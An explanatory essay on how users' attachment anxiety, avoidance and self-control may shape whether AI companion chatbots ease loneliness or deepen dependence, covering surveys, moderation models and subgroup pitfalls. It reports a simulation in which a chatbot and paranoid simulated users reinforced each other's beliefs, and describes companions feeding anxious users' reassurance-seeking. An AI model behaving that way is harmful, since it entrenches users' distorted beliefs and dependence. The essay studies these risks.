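# How attachment style and self-regulation affect whether an AI companion helps or harms

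## AI companions, attachment style and self-regulation

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some users feel calmer and less lonely after talking to one, while others come to need it or drift away from the people around them. Imagine two users of the same companion app. Hannah dreads telling her father that she will not be home for the holidays. She spends three evenings practising the conversation, with the chatbot replying as he might, and calls him on the fourth. Owen installs the app after a break-up. He also feels better after his evening chats, but they run past midnight, and by spring he no longer calls the friends he used to complain to.

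Hannah and Owen use the same software, with very different results. To explain such differences, psychologists have looked mainly at two traits. Attachment style is the way a person forms and handles close relationships, and self-regulation is the capacity to control one's behaviour and emotions in line with one's longer-term aims. Perhaps the companion amplifies habits that Hannah and Owen already had. Or it may compensate for what a user lacks, in which case someone like Owen ought to gain more than Hannah. Testing either idea requires some agreement on what a companion is, how to score the two traits, and what it means for a user to be better or worse off.

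### Companions, assistants and therapeutic chatbots

People mostly use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to answer questions, draft text and solve problems. Developers design companion apps such as Replika for the relationship itself. In *Seeking romance with a companion chatbot*, Jones interviewed the psychologist Andree Hartanto, who lists these apps' usual features: a lasting persona, memory of earlier chats, emotional validation, customisation and, in some products, a romantic mode.

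A therapeutic chatbot is designed for treatment. Woebot, a much-studied example, uses mood check-ins and short daily dialogues to deliver exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (a treatment in which people learn to notice and question the thoughts that feed low mood), and its developers limit its scope. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, reviewed 58 sources and kept the evidence on each kind of system separate. This separation makes sense because therapeutic chatbots have been tested in more randomised trials than companions have, and a good result from a structured course of exercises is weak evidence about open-ended friendship with an AI.

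A person may start by asking an assistant a practical question and end up confiding in it, as Li and colleagues point out, so a product sold as an assistant becomes something close to a therapist for some users. In the survey behind Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 83% of the Americans classed as companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months, while only 8% had used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Some had personalized their chatbot, with 28% telling it how to treat them and 19% giving it a name. *Scientific American* reported that one in three psychologists in a 2026 survey said their patients use AI as a second therapist. The term "AI companion" therefore covers any chatbot that someone uses in this way, whether or not a company sells it for the purpose, because a definition based on product labels would miss most of this use.

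Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship depend heavily on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey of US adults, 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support. Three months later, Elon University reported a much larger figure, 27% of adult internet users, but it included anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement, which was the most common of the uses it counted. Only 20% of this group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. The 20% who had turned to one when lonely make up a little over 5% of all adult internet users, which is not far from Pew's 4% for companionship.

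Young people report more companion use. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that a third had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). About 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so companion use can hardly be confined to people without one. Companion users reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell which came first. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) described a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought help from it with their mental health. This was more common among users in severe psychological distress, almost half of whom had done so. The makers of Replika, a dedicated companion app, claim more than 42 million users, but that figure does not distinguish nightly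 users from people who tried it once.

### Attachment, from infancy to adulthood

Attachment theory began with the British psychoanalyst John Bowlby (1907–1990), who wanted to explain why infants cried, clung and searched frantically when they lost sight of a parent. He argued that because human infants cannot feed or protect themselves, natural selection favoured those who kept a caregiver close. Bowlby described a motivational system that regulates this closeness. While the caregiver is near and attentive, the child feels safe enough to explore and play. When the caregiver seems out of reach, the child grows anxious and looks, calls or follows until the two are close again or the child is worn out.

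Bowlby's colleague Mary Ainsworth showed that children differ in how they respond to separation from a parent and to the parent's return. In her "strange situation" procedure, researchers separated 12-month-old infants from a parent in a laboratory and then reunited them. About 60%, whom Ainsworth called secure, were upset when the parent left and soon took comfort when the parent came back. Up to a fifth, called anxious-resistant, were extremely distressed and hard to soothe afterwards, and seemed both to want comfort and to be angry with the parent. About another fifth, called avoidant, showed little distress and kept away from the parent on reunion. The secure infants tended to have parents who responded to their needs at home, according to the University of Illinois' *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*, an overview of the field.

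In 1987 the psychologists Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver applied the idea to adult love. They argued that romantic partners, like infants and parents, feel safe when the other is nearby and responsive and insecure when the other is out of reach. They asked adults to pick one of three short self-descriptions modelled on Ainsworth's groups, and the proportions were similar to those found in infants. In 1998 Kelly Brennan and colleagues examined which answers tended to go together across a large pool of statements about relationships, and found two underlying dimensions. Attachment anxiety is how much a person fears rejection and seeks reassurance in close relationships. Attachment avoidance is how uncomfortable a person is with closeness and with depending on others. Secure attachment means scoring low on both.

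Each dimension is associated with a typical way of handling distress. People high in attachment anxiety tend to heighten their need for others (hyperactivation). *Partners’ Relationship Mindfulness Promotes Better Daily Relationship Behaviours for Insecurely Attached Individuals* explains that they intensify their efforts to get a partner's attention because they have received inconsistent care. People high in attachment avoidance tend to suppress the need instead (deactivation). *Attachment style, thought suppression, self-compassion and depression* gives compulsive self-reliance and the avoidance of intimacy as examples, and traces them to early caregivers who were unresponsive, unavailable or abusive.

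People who tend to suppress distress may still feel it. In one experiment, Chris Fraley and Shaver had adults talk about losing their partner while the researchers measured skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal. People high in avoidance but low in anxiety were as aroused as everyone else. When the researchers told them to put the thoughts out of mind, they could, and their arousal fell. People high in both avoidance and anxiety were less successful. Treating "avoidant" users of AI companions as one group would therefore be a mistake, since some can shut out painful feelings while others try and fail.

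### Scoring attachment

A common questionnaire for adults is the Experiences in Close Relationships-Revised (ECR-R). It has 18 statements about anxiety ("I'm afraid that I will lose my partner's love") and 18 about avoidance ("I prefer not to show a partner how I feel deep down"). Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the score on each dimension is the average of its 18 ratings. Agreement with some statements, such as "I rarely worry about my partner leaving me", indicates lower anxiety or avoidance. Researchers subtract these ratings from 8 before averaging, so a 6 becomes a 2.

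In *Information on the Experiences in Close Relationships-Revised (ECR-R) Adult Attachment Questionnaire*, Fraley gives the example of an imaginary respondent, Chris, who scores 2.33 for anxiety and 2.17 for avoidance. More than 17,000 people who took the test online in the early 2000s averaged 3.56 for anxiety and 2.92 for avoidance. Chris is about one standard deviation below average on anxiety and somewhat less than that below average on avoidance, and Fraley calls him relatively secure. The online sample was young and 73% female, and Fraley advises treating its averages with caution.

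Popular writing sorts people into four attachment styles: secure, preoccupied (high anxiety, low avoidance), dismissing (the reverse) and fearful (high on both). These are regions on a map with two continuous scales, and nobody has found natural borders between them. Suppose a researcher divides the anxiety scale at 3.56. Two people low in avoidance, with anxiety ratings that add up to 63 and 65, then fall on opposite sides, one secure and one preoccupied, because of a two-point difference on a single statement. Fraley strongly recommends against such sorting in research and prefers to put both scores into one equation:

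outcome = constant + b₁ × anxiety + b₂ × avoidance + residual

Here b₁ is the expected difference in the outcome, say loneliness, between two people who are one point apart on anxiety and have the same avoidance score. The avoidance term matters because the two scores are correlated, at 0.40 in the online sample. A study of companion users that measured only anxiety would attribute to it some of the difference in the outcome that is associated with avoidance.

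Another difficulty is that the ECR-R's statements are about romantic partners, and people are not equally secure with everyone. Security with a parent correlates with security with a partner at about 0.20 to 0.50. Researchers may reword the statements to fit other relationships, so those who study companions must choose whether to ask about partners, people in general or the chatbot. Whether a bond with a chatbot is an attachment at all is a separate dispute.

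Attachment scores can also change over a lifetime. The University of Illinois overview cites one study that followed people from infancy to adulthood. It found a correlation of 0.17 between attachment in the strange situation at age one and in romantic relationships 20 years later, or about 3% of shared variation. Attachment is more stable in adults. Fraley and colleagues followed more than 4,000 people for two years on average and compared their attachment before and after 25 kinds of life event. *Attachment-related perceptions of life events* reports that many events came with an initial shift, but very few with a lasting one. Even a temporary shift is a problem for studies that measure attachment only after months of companion use, because the companion may already have changed the score.

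### Self-regulation of behaviour and of emotion

Control of behaviour here means being able to stop when you intend to. Owen tells himself at eleven that he will put the phone down, but he is still typing two hours later. A standard measure is the Brief Self-Control Scale, which June Tangney, Roy Baumeister and Angie Boone published in 2004. It has 13 statements on topics such as resisting temptation and breaking bad habits, and respondents rate how well each describes them.

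Emotion regulation is the ability to calm oneself and to face a feeling without having to get rid of it at once. Researchers usually measure it with the Difficulties in Emotion Regulation Scale, by Kim Gratz and Lizabeth Roemer, also from 2004. Its 36 statements cover six kinds of difficulty, including not accepting one's feelings, not knowing what one feels, acting rashly when upset, and believing that nothing will help. Higher scores mean more difficulty, unlike on the self-control scale, where they mean more control, so readers can easily misread results when comparing studies.

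A person can have one of these abilities without the other. A disciplined user might close the app at ten every night but open it each evening to avoid thinking about a death in the family. Another might be at ease with sadness but lose track of time. Control of emotion also overlaps with attachment, since heightening or suppressing one's need for others is a way of managing distress. *The Associations Between Attachment Insecurity and Compulsive Sexual Behavior Disorder* describes avoidant people as paying little attention to their emotions and having trouble identifying them, and anxious people as more aware of their emotions but struggling to make sense of them. If a study finds that anxiously attached users fare badly with a companion, difficulty with emotions may be part of the reason, but researchers would need to measure both attachment and emotion control in the same study to find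 out.

### Better or worse at what?

Studies of AI companions use at least six distinct outcomes, including loneliness, well-being, symptoms and time with people. Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, so a person can be lonely in a marriage or content alone. Researchers often measure it with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, in which people report how often they feel left out or lack companionship. Well-being covers satisfaction with life and good mood. Symptoms are signs of a disorder, and researchers assess them with measures from medicine such as the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about depression over the past two weeks. Time with people is the most concrete of the six outcomes, and researchers record it in hours or as the number of friends and relatives in regular contact.

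The remaining two concern the chatbot itself. Emotional dependence is the feeling that one needs the chatbot, with distress when it is unavailable. Problematic use is compulsive or excessive use that has harmful consequences, such as lost sleep or missed work. Researchers do not always separate the two. Li and colleagues, for example, describe "dependency-like use", a persistent reliance that may displace human support or impair autonomy, and they deliberately do not call it an addiction. The measures are also new. Hartanto's group only recently published scales for dependence on generative AI and for attachment to AI.

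Survey questions about giving up the chatbot measure only mild dependence. In the Elon University survey, 24% of companion users said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot, and 36% said they would not miss it at all. Zimmermann, in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency*, reports that 42% of American children aged 9 to 17 who use AI every day expect a month without it to be hard. Many people would say the same of their phone or their best friend, and the children's answers cover using AI for homework as well as for company.

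One user can improve on some of these outcomes and get worse on others. Suppose Owen fills in all the questionnaires before he installs the app and again three months later. His loneliness and depression scores may well have fallen, since he now gets a reply every night. But his emotional dependence has risen, he is short of sleep, and he sees his friends monthly instead of weekly. This combination is plausible. One respondent to the Elon survey, isolated by ill health, wrote of relying on AI "to fulfill my social needs", which describes both relief and reliance.

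Hartanto told Jones that short studies may capture the emotional relief but miss dependence and the loss of human relationships, which may emerge only later. Researchers who tested Owen in his first week would probably have recorded a real improvement.

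## What it means for a companion to amplify a user's traits

Hannah and Owen were different before either of them installed the app. According to the amplification argument, using it makes them more different, in four steps:

1. Users differ before they start, for instance in attachment anxiety or self-regulation.
2. Those differences shape how they use the companion.
3. The companion responds in ways that strengthen the pattern.
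4. As a result, users' outcomes spread apart.

Suppose Owen is high in attachment anxiety and Hannah is low. When a friend takes hours to reply, Owen worries that he has done something wrong and opens the app. The companion answers within seconds, and he feels better. The next time a friend is slow to reply, he turns to it sooner, so he gets less practice at waiting or asking the friend what is going on. Hannah expects her father to forgive her, and after their call goes well, she needs the app less than before.

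This is plausible, but it is also plausible that the evening chats make Owen calmer and better company, and his friends start calling more often. Researchers need evidence for each step to choose between these two accounts.

### Evidence for each step

Few people would dispute that users differ beforehand, but researchers still have to measure the trait before the first chat.

They then need to find that people with different scores go on to use the companion differently, perhaps for longer, later at night, or for comfort rather than rehearsal. The software's logs are better for this than users' memories. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) compared people's reports of their internet use with automatic counts of their sessions and found correlations of only 0.55 and 0.42.

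It is harder to show that the companion strengthens the pattern. A companion with a memory adjusts to its user, unlike a television programme, which is the same for every viewer. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) describes how this happens. Users rate replies and choose settings, and the system also adapts to what they do, such as which topics they avoid and when they leave. Users in turn learn which phrasings work, and after many evenings the exchanges settle into a routine with a chatbot that the user's earlier behaviour helped to shape.

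However, a companion can adapt to someone without making their habits worse. One that had learned Owen's habits could nudge him to ring a friend when he opens the app at eleven. Fabes and colleagues do not assume amplification. If a user becomes distressed when the chatbot is unavailable, they leave open whether the exchanges created the reliance or amplified an existing vulnerability.

To show amplification, researchers need transcripts in which a habit grows stronger in response to the companion's replies, or experiments that vary the replies. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, includes a small demonstration. A language model played users with different levels of paranoia, and each simulated user discussed a worrying event at work with a chatbot for ten turns. The simulated users and the chatbot reinforced each other's beliefs. Because both sides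 were software, the result is evidence that such a loop can occur, but not of how often it occurs with people.

To show that a companion widens differences in outcomes, researchers have to compare users with similar people who don't use one. They usually do this with a moderation model.

### The moderation model

A moderator is a trait or circumstance that changes the size or direction of an effect. Researchers test for one by multiplying it by the amount of use and adding the product to an equation:

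outcome = b₀ + b₁(use) + b₂(trait) + b₃(use × trait)

Let the outcome be loneliness on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means lonelier. Use is hours per day with the companion, and the trait is attachment anxiety, counted in points above or below the average. The four coefficients then have these meanings:

- b₀ is the expected loneliness of someone with average anxiety who does not use a companion.
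- b₁ is the change in loneliness for each daily hour of use, for someone with average anxiety.
- b₂ is the difference in loneliness between two non-users who are one point apart in anxiety.
- b₃ is how much the effect of a daily hour changes with each extra point of anxiety.

An hour a day with the companion changes a person's loneliness by b₁ + b₃ × trait. If b₃ is zero, the change is the same for everyone.

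Now imagine a trial with 200 people. Half of them score one point below the average for anxiety and half score one point above. Within each half, researchers choose 50 people at random to use a companion for an hour a day, while the other 50 do without. Three months later they fit the equation and get b₀ = 40, b₁ = 0, b₂ = 10 and b₃ = 5. The expected loneliness of an anxious user is 40 + 0 + 10 + 5 = 55. The other groups follow in the same way:

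| | No companion | An hour a day | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low anxiety (−1) | 30 | 25 | 5 points less lonely |
| High anxiety (+1) | 50 | 55 | 5 points lonelier |
| Everyone | 40 | 40 | None |

The companion has helped one group and harmed the other, widening the gap between them from 20 points to 30. The two effects cancel in the average, so the bottom row alone shows no difference. This is amplification, and it occurs because b₃ has the same sign as b₂. Anxious people were lonelier to begin with, and the companion adds to their loneliness. If b₃ were −5 instead, the anxious users would end at 45 and the others at 35, so the gap would shrink to 10 while the average effect stayed at zero.

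The average also depends on who takes part. If three quarters of the participants had been low in anxiety, the same companion would have lowered average loneliness by 2.5 points; if three quarters had been high in anxiety, it would have raised it by 2.5. Two careful trials of the same product could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Piotrowski and Valkenburg (2015), in *Finding Orchids in a Field of Dandelions*, suspect that small average effects in research on children and media similarly hide a sizeable minority who react strongly. For companions, Li and colleagues consider dependence and the displacement of human contact documented in some subgroups, though nobody has yet measured these effects across the population.

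b₁ is the effect of the companion only for a person whose trait score is zero, so it is easy to misread as the effect on everyone. If the researchers set zero anxiety at the low group's score instead of at the average, b₁ would change to −5, even though the data would be the same.

The choice of outcome scale can matter even more. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan (2021) explain that some interactions appear or disappear depending on how researchers scale the outcome. If a companion makes everyone 10% lonelier, a person at 30 moves to 33 and a person at 50 moves to 55, so the gap widens from 20 points to 22 even though both scores rose by the same percentage. A questionnaire with a maximum score can have the opposite effect. If Owen is already near the top of the scale, he can become much lonelier without his score rising much. The trial in the table is less exposed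 to this problem because its companion lowers loneliness in one group and raises it in the other, and no rescaling that keeps scores in the same order can turn a rise into a fall.

### Amplification, compensation, selection and persistence

A researcher who finds Owen lonelier than Hannah after three months with the app cannot conclude that the app widened the gap between them. At least four patterns would leave him lonelier than her. Suppose Hannah's loneliness score was 30 and Owen's was 50 at the start, and that without the app both scores would have stayed the same.

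| Pattern | Hannah without the app | Hannah with it | Owen without the app | Owen with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 30 | 25 | 50 | 55 |
| Compensation | 30 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Selection | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Persistence | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

Under compensation, the app gives Owen some of the company he lacks, while Hannah already has plenty. At the end he is still lonelier than she is, but by 10 points instead of 20.

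Selection and persistence have the same numbers because the app doesn't affect loneliness in either case, but they mislead researchers in different ways. In selection, traits determine who uses a companion, so Owen installs the app and Hannah does not. A survey that compared users with non-users would find the users 20 points lonelier, and the app would look harmful. In persistence, lonely people stay lonely. Owen and Hannah may use the app equally, but a study that measured them only at the end would find Owen, the anxious user, worse off, even though the gap was just as large before they started.

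Real surveys often leave all of these possibilities open. *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, a study of teenagers and Snapchat's chatbot, describes Danish research on high-school students at a single point in time. Students who had supportive conversations with chatbots were lonelier than non-users and felt less supported by other people. The chatbots may have made them lonelier, or lonely students may have sought them out and remained lonely. The finding also fits compensation, since students whose loneliness had fallen from 50 to 40 would still be lonelier than non-users at 30.

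Scores from before and after use are more informative only if they are compared with scores from similar people without a companion. Owen installed the app after a break-up, probably at a low point. He might have felt better by spring anyway, but without a comparison group, his recovery would look like compensation.

The patterns can also occur together. Owen may be more likely than Hannah to install the app (selection) and then lose more from using it (amplification). He could also show compensation on one outcome, such as loneliness, and amplification on another, such as time with friends.

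### The rich get richer

Psychologists had a similar debate about the early internet. In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut, Sara Kiesler and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave Pittsburgh families a computer and internet access. *Internet paradox* (1998) reports on 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. People who spent more time online talked less with their families, had shrinking social circles, and became lonelier and more depressed. The team called this a paradox because people used the internet mainly to communicate, and communicating is usually good for them.

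When the team surveyed the families again in 1998, only the link between internet use and stress remained. Depressive symptoms had increased with use in the first 12 to 18 months and decreased with use afterwards. By then many more of the participants' friends and relatives were online, but Kiesler and colleagues could not tell whether the internet had changed or the families had become better at using it.

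For a second study, the team recruited 446 people whose households had recently bought a computer or a television, and surveyed them three times over a year. This time the researchers tested two opposing hypotheses. Under the "rich get richer" hypothesis, sociable and well-supported people gain most, because they have the skills and contacts to use a new way to communicate. Under the social compensation hypothesis, introverts and people with little support gain most, because they find online what they lack nearby. People with good relationships might even lose if they exchange close friends for weaker online ties.

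On average, people who used the internet more saw their social circles grow and spent more time face to face with family and friends. But extraverts who used it more became less lonely and gained self-esteem, while the opposite happened to introverts. The coefficient for use × extraversion (b₃ in the formula) was −0.08 for loneliness and 0.09 for self-esteem.

Kiesler and colleagues found only two significant interactions for social support, one for computer skill and one for family communication. Family communication increased more with use among people who had more support at the start. *Internet Paradox Revisited*, the 2002 journal article on the same research, sums up the results for both extraversion and social support as "rich get richer", but the evidence is stronger for extraverts than for people with more support.

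The study was also correlational, although the team had tried to run a true experiment. They offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and $225 to the rest. Within six months, 84% of the households that took the money had gone online anyway, so the researchers combined the two groups and compared heavier with lighter users. Introverts who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may simply have spent more time online.

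It is also uncertain how far the result applies to companions, although SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes a recent paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that applies it to them. An extravert on the internet in 1998 could email more people. But a companion adds nobody to Hannah's social circle, and rehearsing with it helps her only if she then calls her father. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* similarly distinguishes chatbot support from ordinary online support, because no person is providing the chatbot's support.

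### Using more and gaining more

Social compensation can mean that people with few friends use a technology more in the hope that it will make up for this, or that it actually does. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) separated the two meanings in *Do the Socially Rich Get Richer?*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of research on social network sites such as Facebook, covering 178 samples and 108,068 people.

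Extraverts used the sites more than introverts and had more online social capital, the support and other resources that people get from their online contacts. Socially anxious adults also used the sites more but did not have more social capital, and lonely people had less. Cheng and colleagues conclude that anxious adults try to compensate but do not succeed.

This is a reason not to treat heavy use as evidence of benefit. For example, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that Character.AI users with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to seek companionship there, but this doesn't show which users benefit. The meta-analysis also has a weakness, because a negative correlation between loneliness and online resources is not a b₃. Lonely people may have few online contacts for the same reasons they have few offline, in which case the sites did not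 widen the gap.

### Differential susceptibility

*The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2013) combines these ideas in a general theory of why media affect some people more than others. Susceptibility can come from a person's dispositions (such as temperament or mood), stage of development, or social surroundings. In the model, each of these predicts which media people choose and affects how they respond. An aggressive child, for instance, may choose more violent programmes and react to them more strongly.

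Valkenburg and Peter attribute the double role to how well content matches the person. Content that fits someone's existing beliefs and feelings seems familiar and is easier to process, which makes it more pleasant, so it should have more effect. Viewers have to look for such content, whereas a companion with a memory can produce it. If Owen often says his friends do not care about him, replies that take this for granted will feel natural to him.

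In the model, the effects of media also feed back into later use and the dispositions themselves. "Amplifying a trait" could therefore mean that Owen's attachment anxiety rises, or that it stays the same while its consequences, such as loneliness, get worse. A researcher who measured only loneliness would not know which had happened.

In their review, Valkenburg and Peter found strong evidence that dispositions predict media use and weaker evidence that they moderate its effects. Studies of companions can easily end up with the same imbalance, since a survey is enough to show who uses an app.

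Susceptible people may be more affected than others by both good and bad conditions, whereas vulnerable people are more affected only by bad ones. Piotrowski and Valkenburg illustrate the difference with research on infants who are easily upset. These infants later had the most behaviour problems of any group if their parents were unsupportive, and the fewest if their parents were supportive. Developmental psychologists compare such children to orchids, which need good conditions to do well, and hardier children to dandelions. Anxious users might likewise do worse than any other users if a companion encourages them to seek constant reassurance, and better than any others if it encourages contact with friends. A study of a single app could not distinguish this susceptibility from vulnerability.

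### Naming the trait, the outcome and the direction

In 1961, Wilbur Schramm and two colleagues wrote that "for some children under some conditions, some television is harmful," and that for others it may be beneficial. No finding could contradict this claim. Piotrowski and Valkenburg, who quote the passage, argue that researchers should say in advance which children will be affected.

The claim that a companion's effects depend on the user has the same problem. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), for instance, lists age, attachment style and usage patterns as things the effects vary with. That may well be true, but on its own it would be consistent with anxious users doing either worse or better.

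*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Session length did not predict loneliness after controlling for other factors. In an exploratory analysis, however, longer sessions went with slightly more loneliness among people who felt more drawn to someone close to them, while this link was absent or reversed among the rest. If anything, this is the opposite of the rich getting richer. The interaction is weak evidence because its p-value was 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. An interaction in the opposite direction would have supported the claim that "it depends on the user" just as well.

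Liu and colleagues also sorted their participants into seven profiles. "Fulfilled dependent users" and "lonely moderate users" both scored high on problematic use, but the first group was less lonely than average and the second was much lonelier. This contrast is less informative than it looks because the researchers based the profiles partly on loneliness, which tends to produce a lonely group and a less lonely one whatever effect the chatbot has.

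Testing many traits makes false discoveries likely. Suppose researchers measure eight traits and six outcomes and test every pair, which makes 48 tests. Even if the companion affected everyone identically, the researchers should expect two or three "significant" interactions by chance at the usual 5% level.

A well-known medical example comes from a trial of more than 17,000 heart-attack patients, in which aspirin clearly reduced deaths. *Current misconception 3* recounts that when the investigators divided the patients by star sign, the drug seemed useless for those born under Libra or Gemini, of whom 150 died within a month on aspirin and 147 on placebo. Among patients born under the other signs, 654 died on aspirin and 869 on placebo.

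Such mistakes can have consequences when the subgroup is more plausible than a star sign. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin after minor strokes, in which aspirin did not appear to help women. Only 179 of the 585 patients were women, but American regulators approved this use of aspirin only for men and did not include women until 1998.

Attachment style sounds like a plausible influence on whether a companion helps or harms, so a chance result about it would be easy to believe. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* lists eleven criteria for judging subgroup claims in trials. Among other things, researchers should have measured the trait before treatment began, stated the hypothesis and its direction in advance, and tested only a few hypotheses. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*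 sets out a newer checklist, whose first question is also about the predicted direction.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of chatbot use with a task that did not involve AI. The researchers hypothesised that vulnerable people, such as those who were very lonely, would be more likely to report social impacts. This hypothesis specifies who would be more affected, but not whether the effects would be good or bad, so it would be confirmed whether lonely users benefited most or were harmed most.

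A more specific prediction would be that using a companion for an hour a day over three months makes new users lonelier than similar people who don't use one, and that this difference is larger for users who had higher attachment anxiety before their first chat. The prediction would be wrong if anxious users became less lonely, or if the companion changed everyone's loneliness by the same amount. Emotional dependence and time with friends would each need a separate prediction.

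## How attachment style shapes the bond with a companion

Researchers who use attachment theory to predict how people will behave with a chatbot assume that people bring to it the fears and habits they have in human relationships. This assumption would be easiest to defend if a person's bond with a chatbot were itself an attachment, but psychologists disagree about whether it is.

### Four tests of attachment

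In this theory, liking someone and talking to them every day does not amount to an attachment. Psychologists look for four signs:

- Seeking closeness: the person tries to stay near the other or in touch with them.
- Safe haven: the person turns to the other for comfort when upset.
- Secure base: with the other to fall back on, the person feels confident enough to explore and take on challenges.
- Separation distress: the person becomes anxious or grieves when the other is gone.

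Owen seeks closeness when he opens the app every evening, and he uses it as a safe haven if he opens it because he is upset. He would show separation distress if he grieved after the company shut the app down. Hannah's chatbot would be a secure base only if its support gave her the courage to call her father. It would not be one if she only needed to rehearse the call, because she could have done that in front of a mirror.

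De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that companion users show all four signs. In interviews, 14 Replika users described talking to the app daily, and some kept it open while they worked. In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users who answered similar questions ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship, so this closeness may be limited to apps designed for relationships, or to the people who choose them.

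Software updates provide an unplanned test of separation distress. De Freitas and three colleagues compared Reddit posts from before and after two changes: Replika's maker removing erotic role-play, and OpenAI moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Users complained about both, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that their companion's personality was gone. With both products, people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to long for the old version and to show signs of poor mental health. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) also reports grief among some users after such updates. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of Companion Artificial Intelligences* includes a Norwegian interview study of 25 Replika users, in which updates and glitches destroyed trust and led some people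 to give up the relationship.

People can also be upset because a product they paid for has got worse. To separate grief from annoyance, De Freitas and his colleagues asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion or another favourite thing, such as a car, a brand or a game character. Users expected to mourn the companion more than any other technology, but not to be noticeably more disappointed by its loss. Only the loss of a pet scored higher for mourning. This is better evidence of attachment than the complaints, although people are not always good at predicting how they will feel.

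As evidence that a companion can be a safe haven, De Freitas cites experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to one. They benefited more than people who watched YouTube or wrote in a journal, and about as much as people who talked to a stranger. This shows that a companion can comfort someone, but a safe haven is also where a person chooses to go when upset. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support.

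De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative. College students who used a wellness chatbot for six weeks felt more connected to their university than students without it. But the researchers compared the chatbot with nothing, so a weekly call from an older student might have helped as much.

### The dispute over the evidence

De Freitas goes further and calls companions "hyper attachment" objects, meaning ones that provoke unusually strong attachment. Ordinary objects are always available but do not respond, while a partner responds and sympathises but may be asleep, busy or critical. A companion is there at any hour, seems to understand and rarely criticises, and De Freitas expects this combination to have a stronger effect than any of its parts. His own data support the idea when companions are compared with other technology, but Replika users felt closer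 to family members than to their companion and expected to mourn a pet more. These were also active users, who had presumably stayed because they liked their companion.

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues are more sceptical. In a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, they checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict definitions of attachment and addiction (described in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). They concluded that the bonds can be meaningful, but that the studies don't show attachment or addiction. One of the studies surveyed students who used Replika, and found that 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the chatbot. Someone could give the same answers about a friendly colleague as about an attachment figure.

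The review is not exhaustive, and the records of the original search have not survived. But after reading 51 publications for *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) similarly complains that researchers use words such as attachment, reliance and dependence for different processes. Yan rated 16 of the 22 empirical studies as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate.

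The two sides disagree partly about how much evidence is enough. De Freitas finds a study for each sign, but the evidence comes from different people. Those who kept Replika open at work were not the students who felt more connected to their university. The strict definition requires all four signs in the same person, towards the same chatbot. Separation distress is the best supported of the four. After an update, some users missed the old chatbot even though the new one could do much the same things. People do not normally treat an attachment figure as replaceable, and *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, a 2026 editorial, makes the same observation about companions. Its author adds that grief at losing one can be understandable, and that a strong bond is not in itself a disorder.

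Questionnaires with "attachment" in their title do not necessarily test for the four signs. The scale in *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence* (Kasturiratna and Hartanto, 2026) covers emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. *Human-AI attachment*, a theoretical paper, defines its subject as a one-way emotional bond that people form by interacting with an AI, which is much broader than the four signs. Researchers at Waseda University have devised a scale for attachment anxiety and avoidance towards the AI itself. Someone who trusts their partner but worries that the chatbot's replies have become colder could score high on that scale and low on the ECR-R.

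Attachment style could matter even if few bonds with AI companions are attachments. A man who expects people to reject him may prefer software that does not reject him, even if he feels no love for it.

### The anxious pathway

When a friend is slow to reply, Owen fears that the friend is angry and turns to his companion. At nine one evening it tells him that the friend is probably busy, and he feels better. But he still does not know whether the friend is angry. By ten he is worrying again, this time that the friend has been complaining about him to the others, and he asks the companion about that too.

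Relief comes so soon after asking that asking can become a habit. The reply also addresses only Owen's immediate question and doesn't change his expectation that people will drop him. A companion can keep answering just as readily, whereas a human friend would eventually get tired of the questions or tell him to ring and find out.

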